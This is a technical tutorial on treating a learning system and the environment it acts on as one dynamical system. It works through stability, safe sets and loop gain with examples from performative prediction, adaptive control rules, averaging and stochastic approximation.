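# Analysing a learner and its environment as one dynamical system for safety

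## Writing the learner and its environment as one system

A system that learns while in use adjusts its parameters in response to data, and its actions change the environment that produces the data. Joint analysis treats both changes as one process. It uses the mathematics of dynamical systems, which describes how a set of quantities changes over time, to work out whether the learner and its environment together settle down, stay within safe limits or diverge.

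The learner is the part of the system whose parameters change in response to data. The environment is everything the learner acts on and draws data from; control engineers call it the plant. The update rule is the formula by which new data change the parameters. For a bank that scores loan applicants, the learner is the credit model, the environment is the population of borrowers, and the update rule is the periodic refit on recent repayments. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes how such a model's predictions can be self-fulfilling. The bank charges a high interest rate to an applicant whom the model rates as risky, and the high rate makes default more likely. The next refit then uses the extra defaults as data.

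A system that keeps learning can fail even if it passes a check at every fixed parameter setting. Fixing the parameters and watching what happens is a natural way to check such a system, but it can miss this kind of failure. An example with two variables is enough to show this, once the notation is defined.

### The joint state

Let x(t) stand for the state of the environment at time t: the position and speed of an aircraft, say, or the spread of incomes and repayment habits among borrowers. Let θ(t) stand for the learner's parameters. The learner's decision rule π turns these into an action, u(t) = π(x(t), θ(t)), and the environment moves on:

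x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)).

A state, in the technical sense, is whatever one needs to know now in order to work out everything that follows, outside disturbances aside. If θ never changes, x alone is enough, and the equation above describes the frozen system. Now add an update rule:

θ(t+1) = g(θ(t), x(t)).

Two environments with the same x but different θ now have different futures, so x alone is no longer a state. The pair z(t) = (x(t), θ(t)) is a state, and the joint system updates it with a single map, z(t+1) = F(z(t)). The notation omits the action because z(t) already determines it.

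The same construction works for any feedback connection, whether or not it involves learning. In *Interconnected Systems and Feedback*, Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese stack the state vectors of the two parts to form the state of the connected system, on one condition, that the loop is well posed. This means that the states and the outside inputs uniquely determine every signal inside the loop. A loop of two parts that each return their input instantly and unchanged is not well posed. The update rule above meets the condition because θ(t+1) depends only on what has already happened at time t.

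Two fields reached this formulation separately, one for machines and the other for populations. In adaptive control, a branch of control engineering, a controller adjusts its own parameters while it runs. *Adaptive Control* (Åström, 1987) describes the typical design as two loops. The inner loop consists of the process and an ordinary feedback regulator, while the outer loop estimates the process and recomputes the regulator's settings. The designer sorts the variables into ordinary states and parameters, and assumes the parameters vary slowly.

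Åström contrasts this with a design from stochastic control theory that drops the distinction. It treats parameters as state variables, so an unknown constant is a state variable that never changes (dθ/dt = 0), with a probability distribution over its starting value. The resulting regulator can handle very rapid parameter changes, but it must maintain a probability distribution over the whole state, and engineers can solve the equation for the best control numerically only in very simple cases. This is a good reason to keep fast and slow variables separate when they do change at different speeds. Averaging, a method for analysing slow learners, relies on that separation.

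Performative prediction is the study of models whose predictions change what they predict, usually the behaviour of a population of people. Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ, and they treat retraining as an update rule that fits the next model to the data the current one produced. Because D(θ) has no memory, the same model always produces the same distribution, so θ alone serves as the state. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) lets the next distribution d′ depend on the current one as well, d′ = Tr(d; θ). It writes a round of response and retraining as one map from a distribution-classifier pair to the next, and this pair is the joint state (x, θ) in different notation.

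### Stability, safety and loop gain

A fixed point is a state z\* that the dynamics leave unchanged, so F(z\*) = z\*. It is stable if a small disturbance stays small. More exactly, for every tolerance ε > 0 there must be a δ > 0 such that any path starting within δ of z\* satisfies |z(t) − z\*| < ε at all later times. It is asymptotically stable if the disturbance also dies out, so that z(t) → z\*.

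A disturbance that eventually dies out can still grow large first. In *Internal (Lyapunov) Stability*, Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese describe a system in the plane where every path, except the one that stays at the origin, converges to the same fixed point. That point is still unstable, because a tiny push in the wrong direction sends the state all the way around a circle before it returns. The trip around the circle may be what matters for safety work.

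An attractor is a state or set of states toward which nearby paths converge. The basin of an attractor A is the set of starting points that lead to it, {z(0) : z(t) → A as t → ∞}. A nonlinear system can have several attractors, in which case the outcome depends on the starting point.

A Lyapunov function can show that a fixed point is stable without solving for the system's path, which is often impossible. It is an energy-like quantity V that is zero at the fixed point, positive around it, and never rises along the path, so V(F(z)) − V(z) ≤ 0. For a pendulum, the total energy is a Lyapunov function. Without friction the energy stays constant, which proves that a small swing stays small but not that it ever stops.

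Safety in the narrower sense concerns which states the system may occupy. The permitted states form the safe set, which engineers usually describe by a margin function h: S = {z : h(z) ≥ 0}. The set is forward invariant if a system that starts inside never leaves, so that z(0) ∈ S implies z(t) ∈ S for all later t. In *Control Barrier Functions*, Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) connect this to a distinction from computer science between ensuring that bad things do not happen, which corresponds to invariance, and ensuring that something good eventually happens, which corresponds to asymptotic stability. They trace the basic test for invariance to Nagumo in the 1940s. In continuous time, and for a smooth h whose slope is nonzero everywhere on the edge of the set, the set is invariant exactly when h is not decreasing over time at any point on that edge.

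Loop gain measures how much of a change in the parameters returns to them through the environment. Write x\*(θ) for the state in which the environment settles under fixed parameters, and θ\*(x) for the parameters on which the learner settles in a fixed environment. The loop gain is then

L = (dx\*/dθ) · (dθ\*/dx).

A small change to the parameters comes back half as large if L = 0.5 and twice as large if L = 2. Control textbooks define a more general version with a value for each frequency, and L is its value for slow, lasting changes.

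### Two halves that settle, and a pair that does not

Take an environment and a learner with one number each:

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + θ(t)

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + η(c·x(t) − θ(t)).

At each step, the environment's new value is half its old value plus the learner's parameter. The learner computes a target c·x(t) from the current state and moves its parameter a fraction η of the way toward it, where η is the learning rate.

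With θ fixed, x converges to 2θ, and the remaining error halves at every step. With x fixed, θ converges to c·x, and the error is multiplied by 1 − η at every step. Each half therefore converges on its own for any η between 0 and 1, whatever the value of c.

Now let both move. The joint system is a two-by-two matrix acting on (x, θ), with rows (0.5, 1) and (ηc, 1 − η). Its eigenvalues, the factors by which the matrix stretches or shrinks the state at each step, solve

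λ² − (1.5 − η)λ + 0.5(1 − η) − ηc = 0.

The fixed point at zero is asymptotically stable if and only if both eigenvalues have size below 1. With c = −2, the last part of the equation, 0.5(1 − η) − ηc, becomes 0.5 + 1.5η. For all but the smallest learning rates, the eigenvalues are then a complex pair, so the state oscillates. Their size is the square root of 0.5 + 1.5η, which reaches 1 at η = 1/3.

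| c | η | Larger eigenvalue size | Behaviour of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.1 | 0.81 | oscillation that dies out |
| −2 | 1/3 | 1.00 | threshold |
| −2 | 0.5 | 1.12 | oscillation that grows |
| +1 | 0.01 | 1.01 | slow runaway |
| +1 | 0.1 | 1.07 | runaway |
| +1 | 0.5 | 1.21 | faster runaway |

When the unstable oscillating case (c = −2, η = 0.5) starts at x = 1, θ = 0, the environment's value swings to −1.38 at step three and 1.83 at step six, and the swings keep growing. The learner corrects in the right direction, but its corrections arrive late and are too large for the delay. With η = 0.1 and the same start, the value undershoots once, to about −0.39, and then decays to zero.

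With c = +1, no positive learning rate makes the system stable. Setting λ = 1 in the left-hand side of the equation gives η(0.5 − c) = −0.5η, which is negative for every positive η. Since the left-hand side is positive for large λ, there must be an eigenvalue above 1. The system is unstable because the loop gain is 2c = 2, so a nudge to the parameter returns doubled and with the same sign. Lowering the learning rate only slows the growth. A small error takes about 10 steps to double at η = 0.1 and about 72 at η = 0.01, so a short trial at the lower rate could easily fail to reveal the instability.

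A stability proof that holds θ fixed can fail once the learner updates θ. With θ fixed, the gap x − 2θ halves at each step, so the squared distance V = (x − 2θ)² is a Lyapunov function. When θ changes, the new gap is half the old one minus twice the change in θ. V can then rise because the learner keeps moving the point toward which the environment is settling. A Lyapunov proof for the joint system therefore has to cover θ as well as x.

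Teel, Georgiou and colleagues (2011) state the general point from control theory in *Input–Output Stability*: a stable feedback loop does not require either part to be stable, and two stable parts do not guarantee a stable loop. By the small gain theorem, which they also give, the loop is stable if each part amplifies its input by at most a constant factor and the product of the two factors is below one. In the example, the factors are 2 and |c| for learning rates up to 1, so the theorem guarantees stability for any c between −0.5 and 0.5. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. With c = −2 and η = 0.1, the product is 4 and the pair is still stable.

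Separate testing works when only one part influences the other. Lanari, in *Interconnected systems*, shows that if one linear system drives another and receives nothing back, the combined system has the eigenvalues of its two parts. Setting c = 0 above gives eigenvalues of 0.5 and 1 − η, as the separate tests suggest. The difficulty comes from the return path, so an analyst who wants to rely on frozen tests has to show that there isn't one.

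The same arithmetic applies to populations. In an example from Brown and colleagues, people's outcomes follow d′ = 1 + εd + εθ, and the institution retrains by setting its model θ to the latest outcome. For any ε below 1, the population settles if the model is fixed, and the model fits a fixed population in one step. When both change, the distance between successive models is multiplied by 2ε each round, so retraining diverges once ε exceeds one half, which is also where the loop gain, ε/(1 − ε), passes 1. At ε = 0.6, the distance grows by a fifth each round. If the population had no memory (the εd term), the threshold would be 1.

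Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, analyse an AI agent inside a control loop that may adapt parameters, switch controllers, call tools and rearrange its own workflow. In their sufficient condition for stability, these activities share one margin, so faster adaptation leaves less room for switching. One of their simulations switches between two modes that are each stable alone. Without adaptation or delay, the theory guarantees stability if switches are on average more than 1.30 seconds apart. This is close to the simulated boundary, which was near 1.2 seconds, but the system had only two state variables. Eslami and Yu acknowledge that the constants in their condition may be hard to bound when a large language model makes the decisions.

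### What to decide before proving anything

An analyst has to decide first what counts as state, then which property the system should have, and then what to assume about how the environment responds. The order matters because a property cannot be stated in terms of variables that the model omits.

*Generalized Residual Closure* (2026) includes in the learner's state every internal variable whose lasting value can affect a later response or a later step of learning. By this rule, the state includes the running averages inside an optimiser and a stored note that later answers draw on. For an agent, Eslami and Yu list the physical state, parameters, memory, active controller, workflow and current goal. Omitting a variable makes the system look erratic. In the linear example, x = 1 leads to 0.5 if θ = 0 and to 1.5 if θ = 1, so an observer who records only x cannot predict which will follow.

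Some accounts leave the model out of the state. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, treats performative prediction with memory as a decision problem in which the current distribution is the state and the deployed model is the action. This suits an institution that still chooses its models freely. Once a fixed rule computes the next model from the data, the model is no longer a free choice and belongs in the state.

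The desired property may be boundedness, |z(t)| ≤ B for some number B, which rules out only runaway growth. It may also be convergence to a fixed point or staying in a safe set, and neither of these implies the other. For example, the well-behaved case, with c = −2 and η = 0.1, converges but can break a safety limit of |x| ≤ 1 on the way. From x = 1 and θ = 1, the next three values of x are 1.5, 1.45 and 1.06. Conversely, a system may circle forever inside its safe set without converging. In the example, keeping x safe also depends on θ. If |x| ≤ 1 and |θ| ≤ 0.5, the next x cannot exceed 1 in size, so a designer who can keep θ in that range can keep x safe.

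A system that converges safely may still end in a state nobody wants. The bank's model could settle on accurate predictions of defaults that its own interest rates cause. In performative prediction, a model is "performatively stable" if it best fits the data its own deployment produces, and Perdomo and colleagues stress that this does not imply the lowest loss. Bricman (2022), in *(Structural) Stability of Coupled Optimizers*, makes a similar point about AI alignment, where people optimise a training process that in turn optimises a model. Bricman suspects that good training processes lead to consistent results more often than bad ones, but warns that the stable outcome may be inappropriate. The analyst therefore needs to check separately whether the end state is acceptable, using a standard that does not come from the dynamics.

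Assumptions about the environment's response range from strict to almost none. Perdomo and colleagues assume that the environment responds immediately and without memory. In one of Brown and colleagues' models, the population moves a fraction δ of the way toward its eventual response in each round, d(t) = (1 − δ)d(t−1) + δD(θ(t)). The environment in the linear example has the same form, apart from a one-step delay, with δ = 0.5 and D(θ) = 2θ. Li and Wai (2021), in *State Dependent Performative Prediction with Stochastic Approximation*, give people a state that changes at random, with probabilities that depend on the learner's current parameters. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) assumes the least, allowing the data to depend in any way on the whole history of deployed models. Its example is music platforms, where what people listen to reflects years of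 recommendations as well as this week's.

A small error in this assumption can reverse the conclusion about stability. In the linear example with c = 0.4, the loop gain is 0.8 and the pair is stable at every learning rate up to 1. Suppose instead that 65 per cent of the environment's old value carries over at each step, rather than the 50 per cent the analyst assumed. The environment then settles at about 2.86θ instead of 2θ, which raises the loop gain to 1.14 and makes the pair unstable at every positive learning rate. If the learner's parameters are held fixed, the system still settles, only a little more slowly.

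## Choosing how fast the system learns

A learner can be too slow as well as too fast. *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (Anderson, 2005) separates three time scales in an adaptive control system. The first is how long the closed loop, with its parameters fixed, takes to follow a command or recover from a disturbance. The second is how long the learner takes to adjust the parameters, and the third is how long the environment takes to change, such as the shift in an aircraft's handling as it climbs and burns fuel. Learning has to be faster than the environment's change, or the parameters will always fit past conditions. But learning as fast as the closed loop responds is hard to make safe, because the learner then adjusts its parameters again before the last adjustment has had its full effect on the data.

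### The MIT rule

Åström traces the MIT rule, one of the earliest learning rules in control, to Whitaker's 1959 work on flight control at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Researchers saw evidence of instability early on, but they had no general stability proofs for adaptive controllers until around 1980. In its simplest use, the rule adjusts a single parameter, so we can calculate exactly where it fails.

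Suppose a plant turns an input r into the output kₚZₚ(s)r. The transfer function kₚZₚ(s) is the factor by which the plant multiplies an input of the form e^(st) once it has settled. The designer knows Zₚ(s), but knows only that the gain kₚ is positive. The plant should behave like a reference model with output yₘ = kₘZₚ(s)r, so the controller multiplies r by an adjustable gain θ before it reaches the plant. The two outputs match when θ = kₘ/kₚ.

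The MIT rule is gradient descent on the squared error. With e = y − yₘ, it moves θ down the slope of e²/2, which gives dθ/dt = −αe(∂e/∂θ). For constant θ, the slope ∂e/∂θ is kₚZₚ(s)r, or (kₚ/kₘ)yₘ. The designer does not know kₚ/kₘ but can absorb this positive constant into the learning rate, now called g:

dθ/dt = −g·e·yₘ.

In the course exercise *Predictive Control*, Greiff concludes from the chain rule that the squared error must then fall over time, which would be right if the error depended only on the present θ. A plant with its own dynamics also responds to earlier values of θ, so part of the error comes from settings the learner no longer uses.

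The effect is easiest to see with a constant input R. The model's output settles at kₘZₚ(0)R, and g can absorb the positive constant Zₚ(0) as well. Write q for the parameter error θ − kₘ/kₚ. The output error is then e = kₚR·Zₚ(s)q, and the rule becomes dq/dt = −g kₘkₚR²·Zₚ(s)q. Trying q = e^(st) gives the characteristic equation

s + g kₘkₚR² Zₚ(s) = 0.

The learner and plant are stable together if every solution s has a negative real part.

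Now take Zₚ(s) = 1/(s² + as + b) with a and b positive, which describes a damped spring, and write K for g kₘkₚR². Multiplying out gives

s³ + as² + bs + K = 0.

At K = ab the left-hand side factors into (s + a)(s² + b). Two of its roots are ±i√b, so the parameter oscillates without growing or dying out. The Routh–Hurwitz test, a standard check on the roots of a polynomial, confirms that the system is stable for K between 0 and ab and unstable for K above ab.

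Let a = b = 1 and g kₘkₚ = 1. An input of 0.8 gives K = 0.64, and the oscillation in the parameter halves about every six units of time. An input of 1.6 gives K = 2.56, and the oscillation doubles about every three units. The learning rate, plant and model are the same in both cases. Because K is proportional to the square of the input, R², doubling the input has the same effect as quadrupling the learning rate. A learner that passes every trial with small signals may therefore diverge when it receives a large one.

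One remedy, used by Praly (1984), is to normalise the signals entering the update so that assumptions about modelling error no longer depend on how large those signals are. In the example, with g, kₘ and kₚ all equal to 1, dividing the update by 1 + yₘ² replaces K with R²/(1 + R²), which stays below 1 for every constant input.

Stability also depends on the plant's dynamics. For Zₚ(s) = 1/(s + 1), the characteristic equation is s² + s + K = 0, and both roots have negative real parts for any positive K, so no constant input can destabilise this pair. A sinusoidal input can. Åström maps the stability region for this plant and finds that the MIT rule is stable at low learning rates but can otherwise be stable at one input frequency and unstable at another.

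### Averaging over the fast motion

Averaging explains why slow learning behaves better here, and when it does not. It relies on a slow learner's parameters barely changing while the other signals go through many cycles. Let the input be r = R sin ωt, and suppose the model may be wrong, so that G now stands for the plant's true dynamics and Gₘ for the reference model's.

When θ is fixed and the plant has settled, both outputs are sinusoids of frequency ω. The model's output has amplitude kₘ|Gₘ|R and the plant's has amplitude kₚθ|G|R, where |Gₘ| and |G| are the amplifications at that frequency. The two outputs differ in phase by φ.

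Next, put these outputs into the update and average it over a cycle. The product of two sinusoids with amplitudes A and B averages ½AB cos φ, so

dθ/dt = −½ g kₘR²|Gₘ| (kₚθ|G| cos φ − kₘ|Gₘ|).

This simpler equation replaces the original. It has no oscillating signals, and θ is its only variable. Its fixed point is θ = kₘ|Gₘ| / (kₚ|G| cos φ), which is stable exactly when cos φ is positive, that is, when the plant and model differ in phase by less than 90 degrees.

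If the model is exact, φ is zero and the learner settles at the right value, kₘ/kₚ, at any input frequency. With a mismatch, the value it settles at depends on that frequency. Anderson similarly finds that, for sinusoidal inputs, slow learning is stable if the model matches the plant, but a large enough phase mismatch makes it unstable however small g is.

Averaging theorems justify the replacement by guaranteeing that the true parameters stay close to the averaged ones if the learning rate is small enough, the functions are smooth and the signals are periodic or nearly so. Versions for random signals also exist. Averaging can greatly reduce the number of equations. In Åström's count, a gradient learner with four unknown parameters and a second-order plant needs ten differential equations, and a least-squares learner needs twenty. After averaging, the gradient learner needs four.

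Averaging can also change which learning rule looks better. The SPR rule, dθ/dt = −g·e·r, multiplies the error by the input rather than by the model's output. Its name comes from strict positive realness, a condition on the plant. With the plant 1/(s + 1) and an exact model, the SPR rule is stable at any learning rate. The MIT rule does better in Åström's example, where the plant has a fast extra lag that the model omits. The model is 1/(s + 1), the plant is 16/((s + 1)(s + 16)), and the correct gain is 1.0. For a sinusoid of frequency 3.9, the MIT rule settles at 1.059 and the SPR rule at 21.5. At frequency 4.1, the MIT rule settles at 1.066 and the SPR rule is unstable.

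Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985), in *On a stability criterion for continuous slow adaptation*, prove a general version for periodic signals that are persistently exciting, meaning varied enough to determine every unknown parameter. With one parameter, the criterion depends on the sum of the signal's energy across frequencies, weighted by the real part of the relevant transfer function. If the sum is positive, learning is stable at all sufficiently low rates. If it is negative, learning is unstable at arbitrarily low rates, and slowing the learner only delays the divergence.

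For the SPR rule with the plant above, the real part is positive below frequency 4 and negative above it. If the input contains a sinusoid of amplitude 1 at frequency 1, adding a second at frequency 10 makes slow learning unstable once the second one's amplitude exceeds about 3.5. Kokotovic and colleagues suggest filtering to reduce the weight in the update of frequencies where the real part is negative. A designer can do this by knowing roughly where the real part turns negative.

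Their proof requires the frozen system to be stable, so it does not cover a slow learner meant to stabilise an unstable plant. It also requires the signal driving the learning to be independent of the system's state and parameters. In adaptive control the signal usually depends on both, and the result then holds only near a solution for which the assumption is reasonable. In *Nonlinear averaging theorems, and the determination of parameter convergence rates*, Bodson, Sastry and colleagues let the fast dynamics vary with the slow parameters. For one adaptive control algorithm, their estimates of how quickly the parameters converge hold over a wider region than estimates from a linear approximation.

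### Random data and shrinking steps

In 1970 Ljung, then a doctoral student in Lund, was simulating classifiers that taught themselves and noticed that they sometimes converged and sometimes diverged for no clear reason. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, Ljung (1986) recalls that the work on this puzzle grew into a general method, and that its link to classical averaging became clear only later. In *Methods of Averaging for Adaptive Systems*, Kosut (1986) shows that Ljung's results are closely related to those of Riedle and Kokotovic.

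Ljung (1976), in *Analysis of Recursive Stochastic Algorithms*, which appeared as a journal article in 1977, studies learners that update in discrete steps from random data:

θ(t) = θ(t−1) + γ(t)·Q(θ(t−1), x(t))

x(t) = A(θ(t−1))·x(t−1) + B(θ(t−1))·e(t).

Here γ(t) is the step size, Q is the correction that the learner computes, and e(t) is random noise. The matrices A and B depend on θ, so the learner's parameters affect its data. As in averaging, we hold θ fixed, let x settle into its long-run random pattern, and call the average correction f(θ). The differential equation dθ/dτ = f(θ) then describes the learner's long-run path, where τ is the sum of the step sizes so far. This is called the ordinary differential equation (ODE) method.

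The step sizes γ(t) must sum to infinity, or the learner could stall before reaching its destination. The sum of γ(t)^p must be finite for some power p, so that the steps shrink enough for the noise to average out. The step sizes must also decrease steadily, and the increase in 1/γ(t) per step must be bounded. A step size of t^(−α) meets all these conditions when 0 < α ≤ 1. Under further regularity conditions, and if noise disturbs the parameters in every direction, the learner can converge only to a stable fixed point of the differential equation. It converges to such a point with probability one if it keeps returning to a closed region inside that point's basin while the data stay bounded.

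Ljung applies this to a classifier that sorts numbers into two groups without labels. It keeps a running mean for each group and puts the dividing line halfway between the means. When the two groups are equally common, the differential equation has one stable fixed point, where the line is in the right place. When one group makes up 99 per cent of the data, a second stable fixed point appears, where the classifier labels 39 per cent of the ordinary values as outliers. Ljung needed several simulation runs to produce this outcome once, and notes that simulation alone might have suggested that the classifier always succeeds.

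Two-time-scale stochastic approximation extends the method to a pair of quantities that both update in steps. In the form that Borkar (2024), in *Stochastic Approximation with Two Time Scales*, analyses, with the slow variable written as θ,

x(n+1) = x(n) + a(n)·[h(x(n), θ(n)) + noise]

θ(n+1) = θ(n) + b(n)·[k(x(n), θ(n)) + noise].

Both a(n) and b(n) must have infinite sums and finite sums of squares, and the ratio b(n)/a(n) must tend to zero. For example, a(n) = n^(−0.6) and b(n) = 1/n meet these conditions, and b(n) is one hundredth of a(n) by n = 100,000. On the fast time scale, θ is then almost constant and x approaches its settled state x\*(θ). On the slow time scale, x is always close to that state, so θ follows dθ/dt = k(x\*(θ), θ). If each of these equations has a single fixed point that attracts every path, x and θ converge to the corresponding pair of fixed points with probability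 one.

When the fast variable has no single fixed point, the theory gives a weaker result, because the variable may have several long-run patterns for the same θ, each pushing θ in a different direction. Borkar shows that θ then follows an equation that allows a set of velocities at each point, and he describes predicting which pattern will prevail as an open problem. For the case with a single fixed point, Borkar and Pattathil (2018), in *Concentration bounds for two time scale stochastic approximation*, bound the probability that the iterates stray from the differential equation.

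All these convergence results need the iterates to stay bounded, which Borkar assumes. Mahadevan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning*, prove boundedness for data in which each observation depends on the one before, without forcing the parameters back into a fixed region. They show that the size of the fast variable never exceeds a constant multiple of one plus the largest size the slow variable has reached so far. One motivation is actor-critic learning, in which a fast critic estimates how good a policy is and a slow actor improves it. However, their data come from a random process that the parameters do not influence. Borkar's framework lets the parameters alter the data but assumes boundedness, so neither result proves boundedness for a learner whose actions change what it observes.

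### Constant steps, large steps and fast environments

Shrinking steps suit a learner with a fixed target. With a step size of 1/n, a new observation after 10,000 updates moves the parameter by only a ten-thousandth of the remaining gap, which is too little to be of much use if the target has moved. Ljung says that tracking a changing quantity usually requires a small step that does not shrink to zero. The analysis leaves out this case, though it should still have some relevance to slow changes.

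With a constant step size, the noise never averages out completely. Suppose a learner moves its parameter a fraction η of the way toward each noisy reading of a fixed target. The variance of its error settles at η/(2 − η) times the variance of the noise, which is about 5 per cent for η = 0.1 and 0.5 per cent for η = 0.01. But if the target moves steadily, the learner lags about 1/η steps behind it, so the lower rate increases the lag from roughly 10 steps to 100. A bound on the error of such a learner is more useful than a test of whether it converges to a point, because the noise keeps its parameter moving.

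Averaging is also unreliable for large steps. In the constant-input example with a = b = 1, the averaged equation is dq/dt = −Kq, which predicts that the parameter error decays for every positive K. With an input of 0.2, the predicted decay rate is 0.04, close to the exact rate of about 0.042. With an input of 1.6, the averaged equation predicts rapid decay, but the actual system diverges because the learner is too fast relative to the plant. A disturbance in the frozen plant takes about 2 units of time to shrink by a factor of e. In the averaged equation, the parameter error takes 25 units to shrink by the same factor at the smaller input and 0.4 at the larger.

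Åström reports that averaging often works well even at large learning rates, but an analyst cannot rely on that when approving a particular rate. Kokotovic and colleagues prove that a low enough rate exists but do not give its value. In the linear example of the previous section, averaging recovers the condition on the loop gain but misses the growing oscillation at high learning rates. Unless the rate is clearly small, the analyst has to analyse the full joint system.

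The same is true if the environment changes as fast as the learner. Averaging holds θ fixed until x has settled, which makes sense only if x settles before θ moves much. If the environment drifts at the learner's speed, the average correction changes with time and its fixed point moves while the learner approaches it. If a lender refits its model every week and borrowers take months to respond, the time scales are reversed, with the parameters settling quickly and the population as the slow variable. If the lender refits every few months instead, the two move at similar speeds, and the analyst can't treat either as fixed while studying the other.

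## Proving stability for state and parameters together

Unlike averaging, a Lyapunov function for the joint system can prove stability when learning is fast or when the learner has to stabilise an unstable plant. The designer adds a measure of the state error to a measure of the parameter error and, as part of the proof, looks for an update rule that makes the sum fall.

### Cancelling the unknown term

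Take the plant x′ = ax + u, where a prime marks a rate of change over time and a is a constant that the designer does not know. If a is positive, x grows exponentially when left alone. The controller applies u = −kx, which gives x′ = (a − k)x, so any fixed gain k above a would make x decay. Since a is unknown, the controller keeps raising k for as long as x differs from zero:

k′ = γx²,

where γ is a positive learning rate.

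For the proof, pick any positive number m and let k\* = a + m, a gain at which x would decay at rate m. The energy is

V = x²/2 + (k − k\*)²/(2γ).

The first term changes at the rate xx′ = (a − k)x², and the second at the rate (k − k\*)k′/γ = (k − k\*)x². Adding them gives

V′ = (a − k)x² + (k − k\*)x² = (a − k\*)x² = −mx².

The update rule uses x² because this makes the terms in k cancel. Unlike V, the rule does not depend on the unknown a, so the controller can run it.

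Because V never rises, x and k stay bounded. V also cannot fall below zero, so the integral of mx² over all time is at most V(0). A finite integral alone would allow x to keep spiking if the spikes became narrower, but x′ = (a − k)x is bounded, which rules this out. Therefore x goes to zero by Barbalat's lemma. The gain k never decreases and is bounded, so it also converges.

The proof assumes that a is constant, that the controller measures x exactly, and that the plant has no disturbance, delay or further dynamics. It also assumes that u can be as large as the rule requires and that the designer knows which way u pushes x. If the actuator is wired backwards, the plant is x′ = ax − u, and raising k makes x grow faster. With a = 1, γ = 1, x(0) = 1 and k(0) = 0, the solution is x = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1.

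### What convergence leaves open

Now wire the actuator correctly and keep a = 1, x(0) = 1 and k(0) = 0. Dividing x′ by k′ removes time from the equations and gives

x² = 1 + (2k − k²)/γ.

So x peaks at √(1 + 1/γ), when k reaches 1, and dies out as k approaches 1 + √(1 + γ).

| γ | Peak of x | Peak size of u | Final k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10.05 | 13.1 | 2.005 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 2.10 | 2.41 |
| 100 | 1.005 | 5.77 | 11.05 |

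The theorem applies equally to all three rows. At γ = 0.01, x climbs to ten times its starting value and takes about six units of time to return to that value. Slow learning is the dangerous choice here because the plant is unstable until the learned gain exceeds 1. Fast learning nearly removes the peak but ends with a gain of 11, although any gain above 1 would stabilise the plant, and a high gain amplifies measurement noise.

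The final k is also not an estimate of a. The true value of a is 1 in every row, but k stops at whatever value it has reached when x dies out. Convergence therefore does not limit the transient or the error in what the system has learned. Anderson remarks that such theorems permit a current of a million amperes in a ten-watt motor.

With a little more knowledge, V does give a limit on the transient. V never rises however small m is, so if a is at least k(0),

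x² ≤ x(0)² + (a − k(0))²/γ.

In the example, this bound equals the actual peak. A designer who knows only that a is at most 2 can use the bound to keep x at or below 3 from the same starting point by choosing γ of at least 0.5. A safety case requires a bound on a, although the theorem holds without one.

### Following a reference model

In model reference adaptive control, the plant has to follow a reference model, such as xₘ′ = −mxₘ + r, where r is the command. With u = −kx + r, the error e = x − xₘ obeys

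e′ = −me − (k − k\*)x.

The same kind of energy, e²/2 + (k − k\*)²/(2γ), now calls for the update k′ = γxe, and V′ = −me².

This also explains why the SPR rule did better than the MIT rule on the plant 1/(s + 1) with an exact model. Let q again be the parameter error, so the output error obeys e′ = −e + kₚqr. Take V = e²/2 + kₚq²/(2g), where g is the learning rate. The SPR rule, q′ = −ger, cancels the term in q and gives V′ = −e² for any learning rate. The MIT rule has yₘ in place of r, which adds kₚqe(r − yₘ) to V′. That term can have either sign, so this V doesn't show whether the MIT rule is stable.

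Annaswamy, Guha and colleagues (2021), in *Integration of adaptive control and reinforcement learning for real-time control and learning*, give the general version for several states and parameters. The error obeys

e′ = Aₘe + BΛΘ̃Φ.

Here Aₘ describes how the error would decay if the parameters were right, B is how the controls act on the state, and Λ is an unknown factor for how effective the actuators really are. Θ̃ holds the parameter errors. Φ, called the regressor, lists the signals that the unknown parameters multiply. The update for the estimates Θ̂ is

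Θ̂′ = −ΓBᵀPeΦᵀ,

where Γ sets the learning rates and P solves AₘᵀP + PAₘ = −Q for a positive definite Q of the designer's choice. V is eᵀPe plus a weighted square of Θ̃, and V′ = −eᵀQe. The errors stay bounded from any starting point, and e goes to zero if Φ stays bounded.

For the damped spring of the previous section, with a = b = 1 and Q the identity matrix, this recipe gives

dθ/dt = −g(0.5e + e′)r.

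This rule is stable for every learning rate and every bounded input, including the constant input of 1.6 at which the MIT rule diverged. Unlike the MIT rule, it requires measuring the error's rate of change as well as the error.

The proof requires the designer to know Aₘ and B, and Aₘ must be stable. Λ must be positive definite, which is the multivariable version of knowing the sign of the control's effect. The true parameters must be constant, enter linearly, and act through the same channels as the controls, so that the right control could cancel their effect. The controller must also be able to measure e and Φ, and the equation includes no disturbance term.

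### Persistent excitation

Whether the learner finds the true parameters depends on the data. The regressor is persistently exciting if there are positive numbers T and α such that, for every starting time t,

∫ Φ(τ)Φ(τ)ᵀ dτ ≥ αI, with τ running from t to t + T.

The inequality means that for every unit vector w, the integral of (wᵀΦ)² over every window of length T is at least α. Each window must therefore contain enough variation to reveal an error in any combination of parameters. For two parameters, Φ = (sin t, cos t) satisfies the inequality with T = 2π and α = π, but Φ = (sin t, 2 sin t) does not, because adding 2 to the first parameter and subtracting 1 from the second changes nothing the learner can observe.

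If Φ is persistently exciting, the parameter errors in the general scheme go to zero as well. Annaswamy and colleagues state this classical result for a plant with a single control input.

The regulator in the first example can never meet the persistent excitation condition, because good control reduces the signal variation that learning needs. Its regressor is x, and the integral of x² over all time equals the total rise in k divided by γ, which is 2.41 for γ = 1. Persistent excitation would require every time window to contribute at least α to this integral, so the integral would have to grow without bound.

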